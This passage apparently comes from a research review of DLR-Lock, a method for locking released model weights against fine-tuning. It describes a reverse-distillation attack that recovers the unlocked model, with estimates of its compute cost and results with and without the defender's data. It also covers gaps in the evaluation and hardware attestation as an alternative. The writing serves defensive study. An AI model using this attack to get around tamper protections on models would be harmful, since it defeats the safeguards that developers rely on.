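The recovery also takes little computation in absolute terms. At the optimised speeds in the table, running the locked model and training the ordinary one for 300,000 steps would take about a day on a single H100. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that the recovery takes about a fifth of the computation of a compute-optimal pretraining run for a model of this size. Developers often train small models for much longer than that. Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained their own 0.6B model on 140 billion tokens, and the recovery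 takes only about 1.5 per cent as much computation as that run.

The recovered model was still improving at the largest budget, so a full recovery would take a larger one. The attacker may also lack the data that the defender used. In a separate test with four times as much computation, distillation on the defender's collection brought perplexity to 15.20. Distillation on two versions of C4, another public web collection, brought it to 15.70 and 16.05, so an attacker without the defender's data does worse but still gets fairly close.

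Sakamoto and colleagues add that the second locking phase lets the DLR-Nets compensate for each other's errors, so an individual DLR-Net may no longer match any SwiGLU block exactly. They give this as a reason the attacker can't be sure of a full recovery, but they don't measure how much harder it makes recovery. They also don't test an attacker who recovers only some of the blocks and fine-tunes without recovering the rest.

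The results above come from the people who proposed DLR-Lock, and no independent group appears to have published a test of it. The reverse-distillation experiments cover only one locked model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Other researchers could start by looking for ways to recover the ordinary blocks with less compute, and by repeating the fine-tuning tests with other optimisers and higher learning rates.

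Rosati and colleagues suggest hardware attestation and encryption instead, and these can work together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes processors that keep a model's weights encrypted in memory and let a remote user check what code is running.
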